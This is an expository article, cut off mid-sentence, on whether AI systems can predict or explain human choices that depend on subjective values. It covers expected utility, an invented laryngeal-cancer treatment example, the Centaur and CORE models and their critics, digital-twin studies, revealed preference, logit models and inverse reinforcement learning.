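# Can AI Reliably Predict or Explain Human Choices That Depend on Subjective Values?

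## What does it mean to predict or explain a choice that depends on someone's values?

Some choices depend only on facts that anyone could look up, such as which of two trains arrives first. Others also depend on what the person cares about and how the result would feel to live with, such as whether to leave a job, have a child or accept a disabling operation. Economists, psychologists and doctors have long tried to predict these choices, and the builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now try too. Streaming services infer each customer's tastes from past viewing and rank films accordingly. Villiger (2026) observes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that people also ask chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) for advice on anything from dinner to whether to leave a partner.

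An AI system might predict fairly accurately what people will do without containing any information about why they do it. Explaining how this is possible requires a few terms from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

### Preference, utility and subjective value

A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, so "I would rather have this than that" expresses a preference, but "this is good" does not.

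Scholars disagree about how preferences relate to choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. The dispute matters for prediction. On Samuelson's definition, anyone who predicts a choice has also identified the preference. On the more common view, they may not have, since a patient can choose surgery because her surgeon urged it while preferring radiotherapy all along.

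Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to derive it from preferences between gambles. Suppose someone would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. If we set Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, we can find her utility for Bangkok by offering her a choice between a certain trip there and a lottery between the other two, and varying the odds until she has no preference. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for her. The number has meaning only on her own scale. Another person could also have a utility of 3/4 for Bangkok, even if he dislikes all three cities and she has always dreamed of visiting Cardiff.

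With utilities in hand, one can score an act whose result is uncertain. Its expected utility is the sum, over all the outcomes it might have, of probability times utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Expected utility theory holds that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Knowing how a person ranks the outcomes is not enough to identify that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then being dry with one, then being wet. Under one set of utilities in that order, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility (5 versus 4), but under another set in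 the same order, leaving it at home does (4.4 versus 4). The entry also notes that the theory is about how people should choose, and that it fails to predict how they do choose in many real situations.

The utility number here stands for subjective value, which is how good or bad an outcome is for a particular person, including what it is like for them to live it. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term for more than pleasure and pain, since beliefs, emotions and desires are also part of what a life is like for the person living it. Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, objects that she makes subjective value depend both on what a person cares about and on the felt qualities of the experience, which can diverge. For example, the intense bitterness of a fruit hardly makes its taste good for someone who finds it disgusting. Bykvist would let the person's own response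 determine subjective value. That would make an outside forecaster's work easier, because they would need to know how the person will respond but not what the experience is like.

### A patient with cancer of the larynx

Suppose that a patient has cancer of the larynx, the voice box, and must choose between two treatments. The figures are invented. Surgery gives her a 0.6 chance of survival and takes away her natural voice. Radiotherapy gives her a 0.4 chance of survival and leaves her voice intact. Set life with her voice at 1 and death at 0, as the two fixed points of her scale. Life without her voice then has some utility v. The two treatments come out as follows:

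Surgery: (0.6 × v) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6v

Radiotherapy: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.4

Surgery is better for her when 0.6v exceeds 0.4, which happens when v is above two thirds. If v is exactly two thirds, she considers a certain life without her voice just as good as a gamble with a two-in-three chance of life with it and a one-in-three chance of death. Her doctors can supply the 0.6 and the 0.4, but they can't work out from medical knowledge whether v is 0.5 or 0.9.

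The threshold also depends on the theory of rational choice. Expected utility is the prevailing theory, but *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. If the patient is so wary of the worst outcome that she gives each chance of survival a weight equal to its square, 0.36 for surgery and 0.16 for radiotherapy, she prefers surgery whenever v exceeds 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. Two patients with the same v of 0.6 could therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

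The example simplifies a real study. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, considered a tumour confined to the vocal cords that has stopped the cords from moving (stage T3). Three-year survival at the time was about 60 per cent after removal of the larynx and 30 to 40 per cent after radiation, which left speech normal or nearly so. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives) about how they would trade length of life against voice. Using an expected-utility analysis, they concluded that about 20 per cent would choose radiation. None of the volunteers faced the choice themselves, and Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982), in *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the same journal, objected that the anxiety or depression of a person with the disease would clearly affect the decision.

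Treatment has also changed. *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer* (Upton, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgery may now work as well against T3 tumours as chemotherapy combined with radiation, though the two treatments differ in how well patients can speak, swallow and breathe afterwards. The invented figures therefore illustrate the arithmetic but are not a guide to treatment.

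### Four tasks

One can ask four separate questions about a patient whose v is 0.6 before treatment. The answers in the table, like the odds, are invented.

| Task | Question | Answer for this patient | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the choice | Which treatment will she take? | Radiotherapy | Seeing what she does |
| Identify the value | What is v for her now? | 0.6 | Further choices or questions, if her answers are steady |
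| Forecast the later value | What would v be after surgery? | 0.8 | Asking her afterwards, if she has surgery and survives |
| Explain the choice | Why did she take it? | She teaches, and cannot picture the classroom without her voice | Evidence that she would have chosen otherwise had she not taught |

We can clearly test only the prediction of her choice. She takes radiotherapy and keeps her voice, so nobody will find out whether the forecast of 0.8 was right.

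A program can predict choices without any information about v. In a hospital where nearly every patient accepts the surgeon's recommendation, a program given that recommendation would predict nearly every choice, whether the patients' values were all different or all the same. Upton and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that people with head and neck cancer often decide just to do something and trust their physician, without picking a treatment themselves. Even when a patient does decide by her own values, a single choice puts only a bound on v. Choosing radiotherapy at these odds is consistent with any v below two thirds, from a loss she could nearly accept down to a life she would think worse than death.

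Knowing v is also not enough to predict what she will do. If the chance of survival with radiation is 40 per cent, the threshold is two thirds; if it is 30 per cent, the bottom of the range that McNeil and colleagues gave, the threshold is one half. A patient with a v of 0.6 lies between the two, so her choice depends on which figure her doctor quotes. Villiger distinguishes AI systems that estimate how much value a person would get from an outcome from those that predict the person's preference directly, and he treats predicting a preference as equivalent to predicting which option is rational to choose. This is reasonable for the rational agents his paper assumes. But real patients misremember survival figures and give way to relatives, so the option they take, the option they prefer and the option with the highest expected utility may all differ.

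Researchers have tried to measure v, or something close to it. In *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, Hamilton, Bins and colleagues gave 114 participants short descriptions of life after chemoradiotherapy and life after removal of the larynx. Participants assigned utilities by time trade-off, in which people say how much length of life they would give up to be in better health. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3*, a German cohort study, cites mean utilities of 0.64 for a good outcome with the larynx preserved and 0.56 for a good outcome without it. For poor outcomes, the figures were 0.33 and 0.32. If death is 0 on that scale, as it normally is in time trade-off, the good-outcome figures give a v of about 0.88 (0.56/0.64), well above the threshold. Part of the reason may be that rehabilitation lets many people speak again after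 the operation, so that "life without a voice" overstates the loss.

The value a person assigns to an outcome beforehand may differ from the value she would assign afterwards. The patient in the table chooses radiotherapy based on her present v of 0.6, but if she had surgery and survived, she would put her new life at 0.8. A perfect predictor of choices would predict radiotherapy without revealing that later value. Someone who correctly forecast the 0.8 and concluded that she would choose surgery would be wrong about the choice. Losing one's voice could be what Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls a transformative experience, one that teaches what nobody could know without it and changes what the person cares about.

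A study by Upton and colleagues offers suggestive evidence of such a gap. They asked 151 people already treated for laryngeal cancer to choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each feature carried. Swallowing came first with 25.7 per cent of the weight, then lifespan with 21.5. Voice came fifth of seven, at 9.2 per cent. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, healthy people had put voice second. But Upton and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly. The participants were different people, and those who had died of the disease could not answer. We therefore can't conclude that any one person's v rose.

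Explaining a choice also requires identifying what produced it. Suppose two patients both choose radiotherapy, but for different reasons. One has a v of 0.5 and understands the odds. The other has a v of 0.9 but misheard the surgeon and believes that both treatments offer the same chance of survival, so keeping her voice looks better to her at any v below 1. An accurate measurement of v would mislead someone trying to explain the second patient's choice, because a false belief about the odds produced it.

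Psychologists have debated this gap between prediction and explanation in their own field. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, think that in many areas researchers may have to accept complex models that predict well but disregard what is known about how the mind works. Their abstract also describes a field full of intricate theories of mental mechanism with little or unknown power to predict behaviour. Del Giudice's *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* is named after the mistake of using a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering the trade-offs made in building it. Such models are often deliberately unrealistic, because some bias keeps them from fitting noise in the data. An explanation can also be true even if nobody could have predicted the choice. A patient who switches to surgery after a chance conversation with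 a man who speaks well without a larynx has a good reason, but it doesn't appear in any record of her earlier choices.

### What "reliable" requires

A high accuracy score means little until we know what it measures. A decision aid has to be right about individuals, and a system can predict a group's overall choices exactly while often being wrong about its members. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients choose radiotherapy, the share that McNeil and colleagues estimated for their volunteers. A program that assigns radiotherapy to a random fifth of patients will match the group figure, but it will be right about a given patient only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Human experts can get even the group figure wrong. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20 per cent of patients were willing to give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality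 of life, whereas 46 per cent of the health professionals thought that their patients would be.

The 68 per cent is also below a simple baseline that any serious system should beat. Always guessing "surgery" would be right for 80 per cent of these patients, but wrong for every patient who wants radiotherapy, and a default of surgery does those patients the most harm. A system that scores 82 per cent is only two percentage points better than this rule, which uses no information about the patient, so we would need to know how many of the radiotherapy patients it identified.

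People are also inconsistent, and a forecaster can't fairly be blamed for all the errors this causes. Accuracy is therefore usually compared with test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Accuracy of 85 per cent is more impressive if patients repeat their answer 90 per cent of the time than if they always repeat it. Some researchers divide accuracy by consistency, but the result can mislead. If consistency is 90 per cent and always guessing surgery is right 80 per cent of the time, that rule would score 80/90, or 89 per cent, which could be mistaken for near-perfect knowledge of the patient. Accuracy can also exceed consistency. Suppose each patient has a settled answer and gives it 95 per cent of the time, slipping at random otherwise. Two of her answers will agree about 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but a system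 that always predicted her settled answer would be right 95 per cent of the time.

The hardest requirement is accuracy on choices unlike those the system learned from. A program trained on patients choosing at odds of 0.6 and 0.4 might learn only that most people choose surgery. If the odds of survival were equal, as they may now be for many T3 tumours, everyone in the simplified example with a v below 1 should choose the treatment that spares the voice, but the program would still predict surgery. A system that had each patient's v could work out the new choice from the new odds, which is the main practical reason to identify values even when predicting choices seems to be enough. Even that system would have only the values somebody thought to include. Swallowing mattered most to the patients Upton and colleagues surveyed, and a model whose only unknown is v cannot account for it.

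## How accurately do AI systems predict what people choose?

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task, so a model of how people choose between lotteries can't predict how they learn or plan. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to cover many kinds of task. The paper's results are the strongest evidence so far that one model can predict people's choices across a wide range of experiments.

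### Centaur and its tests

Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues turned each participant's session in 160 experiments into a plain English text containing the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what they won. In one text, for example, the participant chooses a certain 3 points over an 80 per cent chance of 4. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

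The team then fine-tuned Llama, meaning they continued its training on the new material. They kept the original parameters fixed, added new ones (0.15 per cent as many) and adjusted these so that the model gave a higher probability to the keys people had pressed. They ignored errors in predicting the rest of the text.

In the main test, the team trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the other 10 per cent. Before each choice, Centaur received the whole session up to that point, including the person's earlier choices. The score was the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a collection of established cognitive models, each written for particular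 tasks, scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Researchers normally fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, so that one person can have a higher learning rate than another. Binz and colleagues instead fitted each older model with a single set of parameters for everyone in the training group. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that this puts the older models at a disadvantage. Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from the earlier part of the session.

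Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar planning task with magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a cognitive model (lower is better). Another added a third option to a game in which players explore two options for rewards. Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98, which is not much better than the 1.10 of random guessing. Llama is the more informative comparison here, because the cognitive model used parameters from the two-option game and was therefore a weak baseline.

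Centaur also improved on Llama in an experiment with logic questions from a law-school admission test (1.65 against 1.92), a subject the team had deliberately kept out of the training data. It had lower (better) scores than Llama on six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though one of the six differences was small enough to be chance.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks or the answer patterns?

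Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in people's past choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same key nine times will probably press it a tenth time, and a program can predict this without any information about what the keys do. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models when given past choices but no psychological task, though it did worse than those models on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the past choices.

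Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur does best. One version deleted the instructions, another deleted everything except the key presses, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had just the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it predicted best with the original text, so the text other than the key presses must have contributed something.

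The order to answer J tests obedience better than it tests prediction. The key presses in those transcripts came from people who had never seen the order and who pressed other keys when they chose to. A sensible forecaster would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order, and would predict accordingly. The result with the instructions deleted is more worrying for anyone who wants to apply such a model to a new choice, because a description of the situation may be all there is to go on. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

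Namazova and colleagues raised a different problem. A model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it runs on its own. They illustrated this with a game in which one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap halfway through. A rule that predicts a player will repeat her last choice is right on most trials and wrong only when she switches. If the same rule plays the game by itself, it keeps choosing the first option long after the odds have swapped.

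Centaur showed some of this weakness. It predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more like the simulated learner. In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in that game, but they measured total reward and overall exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often the model made the best choice as the trials ran out. Critics quoted by Science (2025) similarly complained that Centaur recalled more digits and reacted faster than people can.

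A larger test suggests that the criticism that these models rely on shortcuts is only partly right. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed different parts of the text across 27 experiments. In the most informative condition, they kept the layout of each session but replaced what the participant had seen and won with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7 per cent of the information they had learned, and their predictions fell below chance. Some of that loss may have come from the unfamiliar placeholder text, and the study tested smaller models rather than Centaur itself. Even so, it is hard to see how models that used only the pattern of key presses and ignored the content of the tasks could have lost so much.

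Oh and Gobet also found that all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did on eighteen unfamiliar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on the familiar experiments, but larger models were clearly better on the unfamiliar ones. Training on millions of choices therefore seems to improve accuracy mainly on the kinds of experiments the data cover.

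The *Nature* authors had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published its article. Two of them, first author Binz and last author Schulz, have since published a different kind of model. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) introduces CORE, which is built from a few established psychological principles, including fading memory and learning from prediction errors. CORE has roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur, yet it predicted held-out choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Centaur's original training data came from an earlier, different collection, which may account for some of the gap. Binz and Schulz also ran CORE on its own, the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for, and it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original experiments.

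CORE did worst in language and social judgement, where it reproduced only 7 of 12 effects, compared with all 11 effects about exploration. For instance, it missed how the wording of a moral dilemma changes people's answers, and how adding an inferior product can lead shoppers to favour quality over a low price. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of these tasks depend on knowledge from ordinary life, which CORE lacks because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. People's values also come largely from ordinary life, so the same limit may apply to them.

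These scores don't show whether such a model explains behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

### Choices between gambles

Gambles should be among the easiest value-dependent choices to predict, because the experimenter states the prizes and the odds. The experimenter doesn't know how much each prize is worth to the person. In the example from Psych-101, the lottery pays 3.2 points on average (0.8 × 4) and the safe option pays 3, so someone who cared only about the average would take the lottery. If getting no points has a utility of 0, a person who maximises expected utility and takes the safe option must value 3 points more than 0.8 times as much as 4.

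For decades, researchers wrote theories of such choices by hand. In the best known, prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and further gains or losses matter less and less as they grow, which gives utility an S-shaped curve. Oh and Gobet recount how Peterson and colleagues instead trained a neural network in 2021 on about 13,000 gambling problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also produced an S-shaped curve without having one built in, and it showed that the value people assign to an outcome shifts with the context in ways that no theory had yet formalised. These shifts make it harder to give each person one fixed utility per outcome.

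Later work went beyond single gambles. Oh and Gobet describe a 2025 study in which Zhu and colleagues analyzed 90,000 decisions in 2,400 two-player games. In these games, the sophistication of people's strategies varied with the game more than theories with fixed parameters allow. In another 2025 study, researchers trained language models to write out reasoning before predicting a risky choice, and found that the reasoning contributed to the predictions' accuracy.

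Centaur predicts choices between gambles much better when it can see the participant's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues used the same large set of gambling problems and estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a predictor could reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur scored above the ceiling, which was possible because the estimate treats each choice as separate, while Centaur could read the earlier ones. When it had to predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones, Centaur only matched the older models, at roughly half of the ceiling. The same happened with choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later.

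A model's accuracy without a history of the person's earlier choices is the better guide to how well it would predict decisions outside the laboratory. Someone choosing a cancer treatment, for example, has not just made fifty similar choices with feedback after each one.

CORE, the newest model with results on gambles, was also uneven, reproducing 9 of 13 effects in choices about risk and delay. Three of its four failures came from one study in which people learn about options by sampling them. The participants favoured whichever option won more often, even when the options were equally good overall, but CORE did not show this preference.

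### Predicting particular people

Psych-101 includes very little about who the participants were, so Centaur's predictions about a person depend mainly on what that person did earlier in the same session. Researchers who build digital twins instead give a language model a large amount of data about one real person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two early studies that reported high accuracy. One created AI agents from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The agents predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when retested. In the other study, Toubia and colleagues put more than 500 questions to over 2,000 people and released the answers publicly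 as Twin-2K-500. Digital twins built from these answers were 72 per cent accurate on questions the researchers had held back. This was 88 per cent of the people's own consistency, so people scored only about 82 per cent when compared with their own earlier answers (0.72/0.88).

Peng and colleagues gave reasons to doubt both studies. The interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. The work on Twin-2K-500 did not compare its twins with simpler twins given only demographic facts, and its twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Both studies also relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which the language models may have seen in training.

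To get a cleaner test, Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 based mainly at Columbia University and including Toubia, invited the people behind Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Each person's twin, built with the language model GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. For each outcome the team measured accuracy as follows, and averaged the result over everyone:

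Accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Suppose a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6. They differ by 1 and the scale spans 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, although the twin got the answer wrong. Random guesses also score well above zero. If the person answers 4, a random guess misses by about 1.7 points on average and scores 0.71. Even if she answers 1, at the far end of the scale, random guesses average 0.5.

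Peng and colleagues therefore compared the full twins with predictors that had less information. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line with each other and 0 if there is no such relation.

| Basis of the predicted answer | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
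| Language model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full twin, with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means that the twin misses by about one and a half points on average. Giving the twin hundreds of a person's answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences, rather than only demographic facts such as age, sex and income, improved accuracy by about a hundredth of a point, a difference that could easily be chance. A model given no facts about the person was almost as accurate, so the 0.748 alone is not evidence that the twins captured anything about each individual.

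### Why high accuracy and weak correlation can coexist

When people's answers cluster together, a program can score well by predicting something close to the average and ignoring how people differ. Suppose half of a group answers 5, the other half answers 6, and a program predicts 5 for everybody. It is exactly right for half of the people and one point off for the rest, so its average accuracy is about 0.92, but its predictions don't show who gave the higher answer.

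Correlation can also improve without accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographic facts might answer 3 for both, missing by one point each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, also missing by one point each time, but correctly showing which person feels less in control. One of the 19 studies had a similar result, with the extra information raising the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

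The measure that matters depends on the use. A clinic looking for the patients most likely to refuse an operation would need correlation, because it has to distinguish between patients. A decision aid that told a patient how bad she would find the loss of her voice would also need the right level. A twin that always rated the loss one point too mildly could mislead every patient even if it ranked them perfectly. The full twins were weak on both measures. Their average correlation of about 0.20 corresponds to roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.197²).

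The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but its researchers measured it within each person, by checking whether the agent's answers rose and fell with that person's answers across many questions. An agent can do well on this test by reflecting what nearly everyone thinks, for example that theft is worse than lateness. Peng and colleagues instead checked whether the twins captured how people's answers to the same question differed, which is harder and closer to what predicting a particular person's choices requires.

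The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers the language model gave with no facts about the person than to those of the people they were meant to copy. The twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were of limited use even as a substitute for a survey, because their average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people.

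### Do newer models make better twins?

Better language models have not so far produced more accurate twins. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and with a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None improved on plain GPT-4.1 at its least random setting, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT as the basis for a twin, perhaps because the questions were so unlike the experiments in its training data.

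Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested more recent models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, similar to what Toubia and colleagues had found, and two older DeepSeek models were the most accurate. Most correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. However, V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known biases in human judgement, compared with 5 to 7 for the other models, so newer models may be improving in some respects. Neither study included the strongest models of autumn 2026.

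The biases are missing partly because the models have too much knowledge. When people are asked how many African countries there are after seeing a misleadingly high or low number, their answers drift towards that number. Several of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were too knowledgeable and logical, but the twins tended to show the textbook effect when an experiment was famous. In one case, they strongly preferred default options in a classic set-up but not in a new one. Their success on famous experiments may therefore reflect what the models have read about people in general.

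The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict people's answers to personality questions, a small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, and both did much better than demographics. Personal data can therefore help, at least when the new question is similar to ones the person has already answered. Predicting how someone would weigh her voice against her life from her answers about prices and personality requires more extrapolation. When Zhang and Ma tested twins on attitudes recorded at different points in the COVID-19 pandemic, telling the models the date and recent events made little difference to their accuracy, so they may be poor at tracking how people's views change with their circumstances.

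### How many of these choices matter to the chooser's life?

Very few of the experiments in Psych-101 depend on people's subjective values. Participants pick slot machines, memorise letters, forecast the weather from tarot cards and say which of three objects is the odd one out. They often play for points, which may add a little to their pay. The experimenter decides how many points each result is worth, so the model has to predict how people learn and handle risk, but seldom what they care about. This is like giving every patient in the larynx example the same v. A model could become very good at predicting choices in such games without being able to tell which patients could live happily without their voice.

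The twin studies come closer, because they ask people about work, politics, privacy and fairness. But they mostly collect opinions and stated intentions. People can say they would probably apply for a job without committing to anything, whereas taking the job may mean moving house. The twins' correlations were also lower on political topics and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. This suggests that the twins may be less accurate for decisions such as whether to have a child or care for an ageing parent, where people may feel that others expect a particular answer.

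None of the tasks described above records a major decision that a participant then lived with, although research on patients who can no longer speak for themselves does deal with choices that serious. Zhang and Ma's results include one hypothetical medical choice, whether to accept a vaccine that carries some risk of its own. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the twins did across the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures.

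## Can a person's values be inferred from what they do?

Nobody can observe v, the utility that the patient with laryngeal cancer gives to life without her voice, so economists and computer scientists try to infer such values from choices. This works fairly well when a person knows the facts and acts on her values. If she might be mistaken, hurried or confused, an observer has to infer from her actions alone both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions.

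### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses rather than from what she says. If a woman takes tea when she could have had coffee, she reveals a preference for tea. Samuelson hoped to base consumer theory on such inferences.

Inferring a person's values from her choices only makes sense if those choices are consistent. If she takes tea when coffee is available, she must not take coffee on another day when tea is available. She also must not choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) define a set of choices as consistent with rational choice if there is one strict ranking of all the options such that the person takes the highest-ranked option from every menu.

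Many people pass this test in simple settings. Akgün and Gerasimou analysed two experiments in which people made riskless choices from menus of up to four or five options, and most participants' choices fitted a single ranking perfectly. When someone's choices don't fit one, economists often count the fewest that would have to change for them to fit. Suppose the woman chooses in the circle just described, and takes tea when all three drinks are on offer. Changing only her choice of juice over tea would make her consistent, with tea first, coffee second and juice third.

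But the ranking inferred from a person's choices may not be their own. If a patient always follows the advice of a consistent surgeon, an observer will infer the surgeon's ranking from the patient's choices. A ranking also doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

### From choices to utilities

To measure strength of preference, researchers use the fact that people don't always choose the same way. The usual tool is the logit model, which computer scientists call softmax. For two options it is also known as the Bradley-Terry model, and it gives the probability of choosing A over B as:

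P(A over B) = exp(u(A)/σ) / [exp(u(A)/σ) + exp(u(B)/σ)]

Here u is utility and σ is the amount of randomness in the choices. The probability is one half if A and B have the same utility, and it approaches 1 as the gap in utility grows.

If the woman takes tea over coffee 75 times out of 100 and σ is 1, the gap in utility between them is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.10. If she takes coffee over juice 60 times out of 100, the gap between coffee and juice is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Adding the two gives a gap of about 1.50 between tea and juice. The model therefore predicts that she will take tea over juice about 82 times out of 100, although nobody has seen her make that choice.

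The model recovers only differences in utility, relative to σ. Adding 10 to all three utilities, or doubling both the utilities and σ, would leave the probabilities unchanged. The model also needs some inconsistency in her choices. If she took tea every time, the estimated gap would have no upper limit, because a person who always chooses the same thing produces the same record whether her preference is slight or enormous.

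The 25 cups of coffee can be interpreted in two ways. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually assume the person always chooses what is best for her, for reasons the observer only partly sees. She may have slept badly on those days and needed the coffee. Many computer scientists use the same formula to describe someone who tries to choose the best option but sometimes makes a mistake. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, but an assistant that brought her tea every day would be ignoring her wishes under the first and correcting her mistakes under the second. An even split between two options is harder to interpret, since it could mean that she values them equally, or that they are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal.

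*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a further weakness of the logit model with a classic problem about buses. The model assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available. A similar problem would arise if patients split evenly between surgery and radiotherapy, and a second, equally good surgeon then joined the hospital. The model would treat her operation as a separate option and predict that two thirds of patients would now choose surgery. In reality, the surgical patients would presumably divide between the two surgeons, and half of all patients would still choose radiotherapy.

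Developers of language models also use this kind of formula. They ask people which of two responses is better, convert the answers into a numerical reward, and train the model to produce responses with higher rewards. Any flaw in inferring utilities from choices therefore affects the training of these models as well as studies of patients and shoppers.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices form sequences in which each step affects what is possible later. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can over such a sequence. The reward is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but much less obvious for teaching a robot to scramble an egg. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from the behaviour of a person or another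 agent what reward they are pursuing.

The method describes the world as a set of states, the actions available in each state and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In the standard version, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

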